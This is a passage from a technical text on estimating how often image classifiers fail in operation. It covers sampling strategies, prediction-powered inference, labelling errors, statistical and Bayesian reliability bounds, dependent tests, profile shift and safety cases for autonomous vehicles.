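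None of these corrections works for a failing input with a selection probability of zero, because there is never a result to weight. If the tester labels nothing from C, the average estimate is 0.00288 instead of 0.00338, and the tester cannot tell from the results that anything is missing. The same problem arises if the pool contains no pictures of snow because the cars recorded only in summer.

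Very small selection probabilities are almost as bad. Suppose a tester makes 200 draws from a pool of 10,000 images, and each image's selection probability is proportional to 1 minus the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen label. One minus the confidence averages 0.05 across the pool, but it is only 0.001 for 20 images that the classifier mislabels with a confidence of 0.999. The tester has only a 0.8% chance of drawing any of those 20, so the estimate almost always misses these failures, although they make up 0.2% of the pool. The estimate is correct on average only because, in the rare remaining cases, a single one of these images adds 0.25 to the estimated failure rate, when all 20 together should add 0.002.

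Drawing a fifth of the sample uniformly at random gives every image a selection probability of at least $0.2/N$. With 200 labels, a single failure can then add at most 0.025 to the estimated failure probability.

### When confidence stops being informative

Li and colleagues tested how much worse stratified sampling performs when a classifier's confidence no longer indicates its errors. They split a pool of handwritten digits into the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the least confident 10%, and gave these groups 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. For three classifiers with ordinary training, the variance of the stratified estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of random sampling. They then trained three more classifiers on data with the labels of two digits swapped, such as 0 and 8. For these, the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times the random-sampling variance.

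A completely uninformative signal would have done about equally badly. If all three groups have the same failure rate, this allocation multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} = 3.25$$

Inputs that differ from the training data can cause the same problem, because a classifier may give high confidence to wrong answers about unfamiliar images. A developer also has the most reason to run an operational test when the inputs differ in this way.

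Li and colleagues therefore proposed using the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, the layer just before the one that computes the answer. They expected these outputs to remain useful when conditions change, because developers can often adapt a network to a new task by retraining only the final layer. Their method, cross-entropy sampling, tries to find a small sample whose hidden-layer outputs have the same distribution as the pool's:

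1. Divide each hidden unit's range of outputs into 20 intervals and count how often the pool's images fall in each.
2. Pick 30 images at random.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five more images, and keep the group that brings the sample's distribution closest to the pool's.
4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out, then label the sample and use its plain failure rate as the estimate.

In 20 experiments with digits, driving scenes and ImageNet photographs, some with altered inputs or training labels, the method's variance was 0.375 to 0.708 times that of random sampling. On average, it needed about half as many labels for the same precision.

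Guerriero and colleagues later found less favourable results when they compared the two methods on five other pools with 200 labels each. Cross-entropy sampling had a lower error than random sampling on one pool, by a factor of 2.5, and about the same error on the other four. On a pool of photographs in 100 classes, its estimates moved away from the true value as the sample grew. Bias could explain this, because the method favours some images over others but applies no weights to compensate. Its estimate is therefore guaranteed to be correct only if the hidden-layer match captures everything relevant to failure. However, Li and colleagues found a stable advantage up to 2,500 labels, so the method may work well on some pools and poorly on others.

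### Looking for failures while estimating accuracy

Random sampling and cross-entropy sampling produce few failures that a developer could use for repair. Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST to find many failures and estimate accuracy with the same labels. It picks the first image at random. For each later image, it has an 80% chance of taking a search step, which favours images with a high risk score. Otherwise, it picks uniformly from the remaining images.

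Suppose the labelled images so far include $F$ failures, and DeepEST now picks image $x_i$ with probability $q_i$. Its estimate of the pool's failure rate at this step is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(F + \frac{I(x_i)}{q_i}\right)$$

At each step, DeepEST counts each failure already found once and uses the weighted new result to estimate how many more are in the rest of the pool. It then averages these estimates over all the steps.

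Guerriero and colleagues took 200 labels from each pool of 10,000 images and repeated every test 30 times. One version of DeepEST used the classifier's confidence as its risk score. Another combined confidence with a measure of surprise. This measure uses the network's internal outputs to compare an image's distance to the nearest training images of its predicted class with its distance to the nearest ones of other classes. The last two columns give the mean squared error of the estimated accuracy, divided by that of random sampling.

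| Pool and classifier | True accuracy | Failures found, random | Failures found, confidence | Failures found, combined | Relative error, confidence | Relative error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet5 | 99.05% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 98.68% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet12 | 80.66% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.59% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
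| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 70.48% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

On the MNIST pools, the confidence version found nearly half of the failures by labelling 2% of the images, but its accuracy estimates had larger errors than those from random sampling on every pool. The combined version found fewer failures and estimated accuracy much better on three pools, but did worse than random sampling on the other two. Error ratios close to 1 are weak evidence of a difference, since each error comes from only 30 repetitions.

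Confidence was a particularly poor guide on CIFAR-100, where the classifier often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Guerriero and colleagues suggest that differences between the training and test images may be the cause. Even on MNIST, the confidence version found few new failures after it had worked through the uncertain images, because the remaining failures were images the classifier had mislabelled with high confidence.

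*Active testing* is the machine-learning name for choosing test inputs one at a time according to earlier results. *Active Testing* (2021) corrects for the selection bias this creates, and reports much more precise estimates than uniform sampling for the same number of labels. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) argues for surrogate models, additional models used to help choose which inputs to label. Retraining them after each batch of labels takes computing time, but can be worthwhile if labels are the main expense. A surrogate is probably most useful if it makes different mistakes from the classifier under test, since it can then identify some of the classifier's confident errors.

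### Larger comparisons of sampling methods

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two models that predict steering angles. The comparison used five budgets from 50 to 800 labels and several risk scores, for a total of 33,000 runs. Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, while simple random sampling was among them in 12. Most of the methods did not differ significantly in how well they estimated accuracy.

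DeepEST and two-stage sampling had the largest errors. Two-stage sampling picks a group according to its total risk score, then picks a random input from that group. Its estimates jumped whenever it found a failure with a low risk score, as in the example with 20 confident errors. Stratified sampling was a good compromise on MNIST. With confidence as the risk score, it found 38 failures in 200 labels, compared with 15 for random sampling and 81 for DeepEST.

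The classifiers in this comparison had accuracies between 57% and 95%, so even random samples usually contained plenty of failures. When the group failure rates $\lambda_g$ are between 20% and 50%, $\lambda_g(1-\lambda_g)$ only varies from 0.16 to 0.25, so moving labels between groups can't help much. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much stratification could save on a classifier that fails once in a thousand inputs.

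Asgari and colleagues repeated the exercise with 17 language models fine-tuned to classify program code, for example by whether it contains a security vulnerability. They tested 13 sampling methods, mainly with 200 labels, and only some of the earlier findings held up. Scores based on the model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while scores based on its internal representations were more dependable for estimating accuracy. The best method varied considerably between tasks and models, so a tester can't rely on a published ranking to choose one.

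*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 selection methods on images, text and Android apps, with budgets of 50 to 200 labels. In many of the 30 settings, half the pool came from a shifted source, such as corrupted images. Methods that choose the most varied set of inputs estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it. This is surprising because a varied set overrepresents unusual inputs, so its failure rate need not match the pool's.

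Zhang and colleagues also describe calculating accuracy directly from the selected inputs, without reweighting. If they did this for DeepEST, their result for it is weak evidence of how well it works, because DeepEST deliberately oversamples failures and relies on weights to correct for this. Sets of varied inputs may give good rough estimates, but an ordinary confidence interval has no sound basis without known selection probabilities. For an estimate that must withstand scrutiny, stratified random sampling with a reasonable number of labels in every large group seems the safest choice.

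### Predicting the missing labels

Most of the pool remains unlabelled, but it can still contribute to the estimate. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference for this purpose in 2023. Suppose a second model gives each input a score $g(x)$, its predicted probability that the classifier fails on $x$. With $L$ randomly chosen labelled inputs and $U$ unlabelled ones, the estimate is

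$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{t}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g(x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \big(I(x_i) - t\,g(x_i)\big)$$

The sum over unlabelled inputs predicts the failure rate, and the sum over labelled inputs corrects the bias in that prediction. The number $t$ is the weight given to the predictions. It is 1 in the original version, which *PERRY* (2025) describes, and setting it to 0 leaves the predictions out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $t$, even if the predictions are biased, and that a suitable $t$ guarantees a variance no higher than with labels alone.

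The choice of $t$ matters a lot when failures are rare. Suppose the second model flags 90% of the failures in the three-group example, but also 1% of the correct answers. If the unlabelled pool is very large, setting $t$ to 1 gives three times the variance of random sampling, because false alarms outnumber real failures by more than three to one. The best value of $t$ is about 0.23, which requires 21% fewer labels than random sampling.

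The tester could save far more labels by using the same flags to decide which inputs to label. Flagged inputs make up 1.3% of the pool, but stratified sampling with an optimal allocation would use 23% of the labels on them and need 83% fewer labels than random sampling. This saving again assumes that the tester can guess the failure rates in both groups, but it suggests that a good failure detector is much more useful for choosing inputs than for filling in missing results.

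The second model also needs to be independent of the labels used to correct it. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation with 200 labels, in which 95% confidence intervals had an average length of 1.15 with labels alone, 0.45 with an ideal predictor and 1.22 with a poor one. When the same labels both trained and corrected the predictor, the intervals contained the true value only 87.1% of the time instead of 95%. Cross-fitting, which trains the predictor on some of the labels and corrects it with the others, raised coverage to 94.0%, with an average interval length of 0.56.

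Treating the predictions as if they were labels is never safe. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this leads to false positive findings, and gives formulas for how many true labels a study needs. If the predictions are uninformative, that number is the same as for a study without them.

### How labelling errors distort a small failure rate

All these methods assume that the labels are correct. If people wrongly judge a fraction $f$ of the correct answers to be failures and miss a fraction $m$ of the real failures, the observed failure rate is on average

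$$\lambda_{\text{obs}} = (1-m)\,\lambda + f\,(1-\lambda)$$

With a true pmi of 0.00338, $f = 1\%$ and $m = 10\%$, this is $0.0030 + 0.0100 = 0.0130$. The classifier appears to fail nearly four times as often as it actually does, and 77% of the apparent failures are labelling errors. With 10,000 labels, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.011 to 0.015, far above the true value. Zhao calls this kind of result false precision. More labels of the same quality would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

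If the error rates are known, the tester can solve the equation for $\lambda$, as in the earlier correction for class shares. But the estimate is very sensitive to $f$. With an observed rate of 0.0130, assuming $f$ is 0.8% gives a pmi of 0.0056, and assuming 1.2% gives 0.0011.

It is usually better to have an expert recheck every apparent failure. A random sample of 1,000 labels would contain only about 13, so this takes little work and removes most of the false alarms. The estimate would then be slightly too low, at about 0.0030, because of the failures that people missed. Only about one in 3,000 inputs is a missed failure, so the expert would have to recheck thousands of apparent successes to find a few.

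Missed failures become a serious problem if labellers see the classifier's answer before they decide, since they may just agree with it. If they miss half of the failures, the estimated pmi is half the true value. Hiding the classifier's answer until they have labelled the input avoids this.

When samples are weighted, one labelling mistake can change the estimate a lot. In the pool with 20 confident errors, wrongly marking one correct answer with a confidence of 0.999 as a failure would add 0.25 to the estimate. The tester should therefore recheck the apparent failures with the largest weights first.

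## How strong a reliability claim the results support

A reliability claim needs an upper bound on the pmi and a level of confidence in that bound. An estimated failure probability alone does not justify releasing a classifier, because even an estimate of zero can result from luck. The sample sizes below assume simple random sampling and correct labels. Weighted samples need bounds based on their own variance.

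### Tests without failures

Suppose the tester draws $n$ inputs independently from the operational profile. A classifier with a pmi of $p$ passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the pmi is below a limit $p_0$, the tester needs enough tests that a classifier exactly at the limit would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}$$

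Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per test is below 0.001 requires 2,995 tests without a failure. For a limit of 0.0001, it requires 29,956. At 99% confidence, the numbers are 4,603 and 46,050.

Regulators have dealt with limits of this size. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, report that the protection systems at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had target pfds of 0.001 for the primary system, which relied on software, and 0.0001 for the hard-wired secondary system.

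Even a classifier with a pmi of 0.0005, half the limit of 0.001, has only a 22% chance of passing, because it must get through 2,995 tests without a failure.

### Tests with some failures

A tester can allow for a few failures by planning a longer test. If the plan permits up to $s$ failures, the number of tests must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=0}^{s} \binom{n}{k}\, p_0^k\, (1-p_0)^{n-k} \le 0.05$$

The left side is the probability that a classifier exactly at the limit has $s$ failures or fewer. For a limit of 0.001 and 95% confidence, it gives these plans:

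| Failures permitted | Tests needed | Chance of passing with a pmi of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

All five plans support the same claim. The longer ones cost more labels but are less likely to reject a good classifier.

The tester has to choose a plan before seeing the results. Suppose the tester starts with the first plan, sees one failure, and switches to the second by running another 1,747 tests. A classifier with a pmi of 0.001 now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data, but they need stricter limits at each look.

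A developer who retrains the classifier to repair a failure cannot continue the earlier count of successes, because those successes belong to a different classifier and the retraining may have introduced new failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad repair to a conventional program could likewise reduce its reliability by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long run without failures afterwards.

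### Why testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates

Since the number of tests needed grows in proportion to $1/p_0$, some requirements are too strict to verify by testing. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the best-known example, a limit of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. Even this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

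Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such software. If the probability of failure is $10^{-9}$ in a 10-hour mission, the average time to a failure is $10^{10}$ hours. Seeing one failure would take over 1.1 million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time.

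Faster testing helps only systems that rarely receive inputs. Butler and Finelli consider a program that takes a tenth of a second to test on each input. If it receives one input a day in use, the expected test time for the same requirement falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control program receives at least ten inputs a second, so its failure probability per input has to be about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

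A computer can run an image classifier much faster than a camera takes pictures, but someone still has to determine the true labels. Claiming a pmi below $10^{-9}$ with 95% confidence takes about three billion labelled images. At two seconds per image, one person working day and night would need 190 years to label them.

Extrapolating from earlier improvements doesn't solve the problem either. Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after further repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted a simple model to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after its first repair to 0.0008 after its sixth. Even if the trend continued exactly, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the flight-control requirement, and finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years.

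Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70. They attributed this to frequent faults appearing first, so the remaining faults are rarer, take longer to find and matter less. They also concluded that combining test results with evidence from design and good engineering practice raises the reliability level an assessor can validate, but not enough for requirements like $10^{-9}$.

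### What a prior adds

A confidence of 95% means that the test would reject a classifier at the limit 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a classifier that passes is good enough. Suppose that 90% of the classifiers developers submit have a pmi of 0.001, which is the limit, and the other 10% have a pmi of 0.0001. Then 5% of the first kind and 74% of the second would pass a test of 2,995 inputs without a failure, so about 38% of the classifiers that pass would be at the limit.

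To calculate the probability that a particular classifier is good enough, an assessor needs a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what is plausible before the test. The assessor then applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior by the probability of the test results and rescaling the product to get the posterior, the distribution after the test.

A uniform prior treats every pmi from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $n$ successes, the posterior density is $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. The probability that the next $m$ inputs also cause no failure is

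$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When $m = n$, this is just over one half. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior and sees 2,995 successes should therefore expect only about an even chance that the next 2,995 inputs will all succeed. For ten times as many inputs, the chance is about 9%.

A uniform prior is extremely pessimistic about a well-made system, even though it looks neutral. An assessor who uses it would have to believe before the test that the pmi has a 99.9% probability of being above 0.001, and that the classifier is as likely as not to be wrong more than half the time. An assessor with relevant evidence can justify a more favourable prior, but the choice then affects the conclusion. Salako and Zhao compare three priors from the beta family, a common choice for probabilities, each with an average pfd of 0.0001.

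| Beta prior | Confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0001, before testing | After 10,000 tests without failure |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 20{,}000$ | 60% | 80% |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 10{,}000$ | 63% | 86% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 1{,}000$ | 83% | 98% |

Adding 10,000 to each $\beta$ gives the last column. An assessor who knew only that the average was 0.0001 could have picked any of these priors. With the third, most of the confidence comes from the shape of the prior.

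### The worst prior consistent with a partial belief

In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 75% confident that the pfd is at most 0.00001", instead of a complete prior distribution. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe the method and use this belief as an example. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the pfd is at most $\epsilon$, and let $b$ be the larger bound that the assessor wants to claim. The worst prior has only two points:

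- It puts the probability $\theta$ at $\epsilon$. Of all the pfd values that satisfy the stated belief, this one makes a run of successes least likely, so the successes support it least.
- It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $b$. Of all the values that violate the claim, these are the most likely to produce a run of successes.

After $n$ tests without failure, the confidence that the pfd is below $b$ is then at least

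$$c = \frac{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n}$$

With $\theta = 0.75$, $\epsilon = 0.00001$, $b = 0.0001$ and 20,509 tests, $(1-\epsilon)^n$ is 0.815 and $(1-b)^n$ is 0.129, so

$$c = \frac{0.75 \times 0.815}{0.75 \times 0.815 + 0.25 \times 0.129} = 0.95$$

This is about a third fewer tests than the 29,956 needed to support the claim without a prior. The number needed depends on how strong the initial belief is. About 8,300 tests are enough at 90% prior confidence, but at 50% the assessor needs about 32,700, which is more than without any prior.

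The worst prior also depends on which question the assessor asks. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability that a system will run without failure in the future. Suppose the assessor in the example wants the chance of another 20,509 successes. A very bad system would probably have failed already, and a very good one would probably survive, so the worst prior places the remaining 25% between them, at a pfd of about 0.000047. The chance of a second run without failure is then 76%. This is much better than the 50% from a uniform prior, though the assessor might have expected more after reaching 95% confidence in the bound.

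Conservative inference guards against filling in a partial belief too optimistically, but it takes that belief as given. The 95% is therefore justified only if the initial 75% is. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of prior knowledge hard to obtain for deep learning. An assessor might derive it from how similar classifiers performed in earlier products, as long as the new test data doesn't include those results.

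### When tests depend on one another

All these calculations assume that the outcome of one test does not change the probabilities for the next. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption, so a thousand successful frames from one sunny afternoon provide much less evidence than successful tests on a thousand separate signs.

Salako and Zhao use a model by Jerome Klotz to represent this. It has two parameters, the pfd $x$ and the probability $\lambda_F$ that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is

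$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda_F)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $\lambda_F = x$, the tests are independent and the formula becomes $(1-x)^n$. If instead $x = 0.001$ and $\lambda_F = 0.9$, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the system has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 tests, compared with 5% if the tests were independent. Reducing this chance to 5% would take nearly 30,000 tests, about ten times as many.

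In the extreme case, $\lambda_F = 1$ and the probability of passing is $1-x$, however long the test. Salako and Zhao point out that a system with a pfd worse than 0.0001 can then pass any number of tests with a probability of up to 0.9999. This could happen if all the tests are unusually easy, or if the oracle misses every failure.

An assessor may consider such dependence unlikely but be unable to rule it out. In the earlier example, suppose the assessor assigns a 5% probability to positive dependence between tests and none to negative dependence. In the worst case for the claim, this entire 5% is assigned to a system with a pfd just above 0.0001 and $\lambda_F = 1$. Confidence in the bound then changes as follows.

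| Tests without failure | Confidence, tests certainly independent | Confidence, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 20,509 | 95% | 89% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls, so no number of successful tests can justify the 95% claim. Salako and Zhao prove that, in their models, confidence eventually falls to zero if the system cannot be perfect and there is any doubt about positive dependence. Even a good system with a pfd of 0.00001 would probably have failed by the 300,000th independent test, so that many successes without a failure make it more likely that something is wrong with the tests.

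The decline does not occur if the assessor assigns enough probability to a pfd of exactly zero, which might be reasonable for a very simple protection system. With $\epsilon = 0$ and the same 5% doubt, confidence would rise towards 94%. Salako and Zhao don't expect autonomous vehicles to be perfect, since they rely on machine learning, and assuming perfection would be equally hard to defend for an image classifier.

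A few failures can help support a reliability claim, because one failure among many successes rules out perfect dependence between outcomes. Further successes can then raise confidence towards certainty if the initial belief in the system was strong enough. But each failure greatly increases the number of tests needed. Doubts about negative dependence, where failures and successes tend to alternate, make almost no difference when there are no failures.

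These results describe the worst case, and a tester can do a lot to make it implausible. A fixed image classifier has no memory of earlier images. If the tester really draws each input independently from the profile, the outcomes are independent too. Dependence enters mainly through the collection of the pool, for example when many images come from the same car. Suppose the pool contains $m$ images from each of several cars, and two outcomes from the same car have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the estimated failure rate is then larger than for independent images by a factor of

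$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 100 images from each of 30 cars and a correlation of only 0.05 between images from the same car, the design effect is 5.95, so the 3,000 images give about as much information as 500 independent ones. A tester with the same labelling budget would learn more from ten images from each of 300 cars, which reduces the design effect to 1.45. Mixing known failures in with other images and labelling them again would show whether the oracle detects them.

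### The cost of a wrong profile

A perfect random sample from the wrong profile supports a claim about the wrong users. Let $P$ be the profile the tester used, $Q$ the true one, and $F$ the set of inputs on which the classifier fails. The pmi is the probability of $F$, so the error is

$$\lambda_Q - \lambda_P = Q(F) - P(F)$$

The total variation distance between two profiles is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs:

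$$d(P,Q) = \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{X}} |q(x) - p(x)|\,dx$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the two profiles. Since $F$ is one of the sets $A$, the pmi can differ by at most $d(P,Q)$.

In the three-group example, A, B and C have failure rates of 0.1%, 2% and 50%. Suppose that 5.1 percentage points of use move from A to B, so the shares change from 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% to 84.9%, 15% and 0.1%. If the inputs within each group keep the same mix, the distance is 0.051 and the new pmi is

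$$0.849 \times 0.001 + 0.15 \times 0.02 + 0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.00435$$

The pmi has risen by about 0.001 from 0.00338. The general bound would have allowed a rise of 0.051, to 0.054. A rise that large would require the classifier to be right on all the inputs that disappeared and wrong on all the new ones.

Without further knowledge, the general bound makes claims of a low pmi very sensitive to differences between the tested profile and the true one. If 29,956 failure-free tests support a pmi below 0.0001 under the tested profile, the assessor can claim a pmi below 0.001 under the true profile only if the distance between the two profiles is at most 0.0009. The assessor could not establish from any realistic log that two profiles over images are that close.

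An assessor can get a tighter bound from knowledge of the failure rates. If the mix within each group stays the same, any share of use that moves leaves a group with at least the lowest failure rate and enters one with at most the highest. Therefore

$$|\lambda_Q - \lambda_P| \le d \times (\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min})$$

where $d$ is now the distance between the two sets of group shares. For the three groups, this gives $0.051 \times 0.499 = 0.025$. If the assessor also knows that the share of C has not changed, only A and B matter, and the bound becomes $0.051 \times 0.019 = 0.00097$, which is exactly the change in the example.

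Wiesbrock's classifier of cats and dogs shows the same effect. A tester would measure an accuracy of 94% with 900 cat images and 100 dog images, and 86% with the numbers reversed. The share of cats differs by 0.8 between the two tests, but accuracy changes by only 8 percentage points because the failure rates for cats and dogs differ by 10. This may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about how much errors in the profile matter. Such errors matter a great deal when users may send more of the inputs on which the classifier does badly, but little if it does about equally well on everything.

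The tighter bound needs evidence that the mix within groups is stable. The assessor can check this by sampling recent inputs from B and comparing their conditions and failure rate with those in the test.

The assessor can also make a claim for a whole range of profiles. Suppose the tests give upper bounds of 0.002, 0.03 and 0.6 on the failure rates in A, B and C, and usage data show that B makes up at most 16% of use and C at most 0.2%. The worst profile in this range has both at their maximum, so the pmi is at most

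$$0.838 \times 0.002 + 0.16 \times 0.03 + 0.002 \times 0.6 = 0.0077$$

All the bounds have to hold at once. To claim 95% confidence in the result, the assessor can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the usage data and another 2.5% for the three failure rates together. Each failure rate then needs a bound with about 99.2% confidence.

### A template for a complete claim

The claim "The classifier is 99.9% reliable" omits most of the information a reader would need to check it. A complete claim for a road-sign classifier could use the following template, which is similar to an assessment record that Zhao proposes.

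| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Users | Drivers of the northern fleet |
| Demand | One road sign, from the moment it becomes readable until the car passes it |
| Failure | The classifier's final label for the sign is wrong, according to two people who have not seen its answer |
| Profile | All signs the fleet passed in the last twelve months, estimated from a random sample of cars and days |
| Model version | The exact weights, image-processing software and camera model |
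| Evidence | 4,742 signs drawn independently from this profile, with at most one failure permitted in advance and one observed |
| Bound | Fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 signs |
| Confidence | 95%, by the exact binomial calculation |
| Assumptions | Independent outcomes, correct labels and no change in the profile |

An assessor should state how wrong the profile and the assumptions could be without invalidating the bound. This example leaves no room for error, because one failure in 4,742 tests only just supports the bound. An assessor who expects the profile to be slightly wrong should therefore plan a larger test or claim a weaker bound.

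Assessors also have to set the acceptance limit before the test and compare it with the upper bound rather than the estimate. Zhao illustrates this with an invented customer-support service that uses a language model. The service is acceptable only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The assessment gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance, even though the estimate is below the limit.

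The service's true failure rate could easily be 1.8% or lower, so the result doesn't prove that the service fails too often. A larger test might show whether it does. For example, 27 failures in 1,500 independent conversations would also give an estimate of 1.8%, but the upper bound would be just under 2.5%.

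## Using the estimate in a safety case and keeping it valid

A vehicle or medical device can be unsafe even if its classifier has a low upper bound on the pmi, because the classifier only labels images and any harm depends on what the rest of the system does with the labels. Engineers connect the bound to the safety of the whole system in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Some industries must produce one, including nuclear power in the UK.

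Dong and colleagues build their safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement the developer has to defend, and evidence is a test result or an analysis. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence, or a set of narrower claims, to the claim they support. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Because this is vague, they replace it with the claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements, and add a side-claim that meeting them is enough for acceptable safety.

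### From a hazard to a required pmi

One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. The engineers carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they ask what would happen if each data flow inside the vehicle arrived too late, had the wrong value or had no value. A wrong value passed from object detection to path planning means the classifier has mislabelled something. The vehicle might then steer erratically, come too close to a pipeline, hit it or fail to inspect it.

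A fault tree turns such chains of events into a calculation. The hazard is at the top, the failures that could cause it are at the bottom, and gates join them. Any one failure is enough at an OR gate, while all of them must happen at an AND gate. For rare, independent failures, probabilities roughly add at an OR gate and multiply at an AND gate.

Dong and colleagues derive no numerical target, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the vehicle may come too close to an object in at most 1 in 1,000 missions. The engineers reserve 0.0006 of this for thruster failures and other causes, which leaves 0.0004 for misclassification. The vehicle meets 20 objects per mission, and a mislabelled object causes trouble only if a sonar-based backup also fails, which happens 2% of the time. If $\lambda$ is the pmi for dangerous mistakes, then

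$$20 \times \lambda \times 0.02 \le 0.0004 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda \le 0.001$$

This assumes the backup fails independently of the classifier. But air bubbles in rough water can both blur the camera picture and scatter sound. If the backup fails in 20% of the cases where the classifier fails, the required pmi drops to 0.0001. The engineers therefore need the backup's failure rate on inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and using its overall failure rate instead could be very optimistic.

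The limit of 1 in 1,000 missions is a decision about acceptable risk. Dong and colleagues list several principles regulators apply. In the UK, risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US has a similar rule for medical devices. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest comparing it with the divers and remote operators who do the work now, but warn that data on how safely they do it may be lacking.

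### From test evidence back to the claim

If 2,995 independently sampled objects produce no dangerous mistake, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the pmi is below 0.001. That claim covers one branch of the tree. The safety case still needs evidence for the 2%, the 20 objects per mission and the other branches.

Dong and colleagues distinguish four functions within object detection: labelling an object, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it. They develop the argument only for labelling. It follows the steps of their cell-based assessment model and turns each of the model's assumptions into a side-claim. This makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but each one still needs its own justification.

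They tried the method on two robots that used YOLOv3, a common object detector. The simulated underwater vehicle followed a planned route in a simulated wave tank, recognized six kinds of object and then docked. The physical ground vehicle recognized five kinds of traffic sign. For each robot, they trained one detector normally and another with adversarial training. The table gives average precision on test images, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

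| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, all six objects | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Underwater vehicle, docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Ground vehicle, all five signs | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| Ground vehicle, one-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's pmi. They warn that it may have made the ground vehicle less reliable, because average precision fell so much. Losses on some individual classes were also larger than the averages show. The underwater vehicle has to find the docking cage at the end of every mission, so the fall in average precision for that class from 0.911 to 0.715 could matter more than the overall score suggests.

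The pmi estimates are uncertain because they assume uniform noise around each image and may count the profile twice. The double counting probably matters less for the underwater vehicle, whose estimated profile was fairly flat. But that profile came from simulated missions, so it describes the simulator's water and lighting. Neither study had a numerical target, so neither could conclude whether the classifier was good enough.

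### Failures per image and failures per mission

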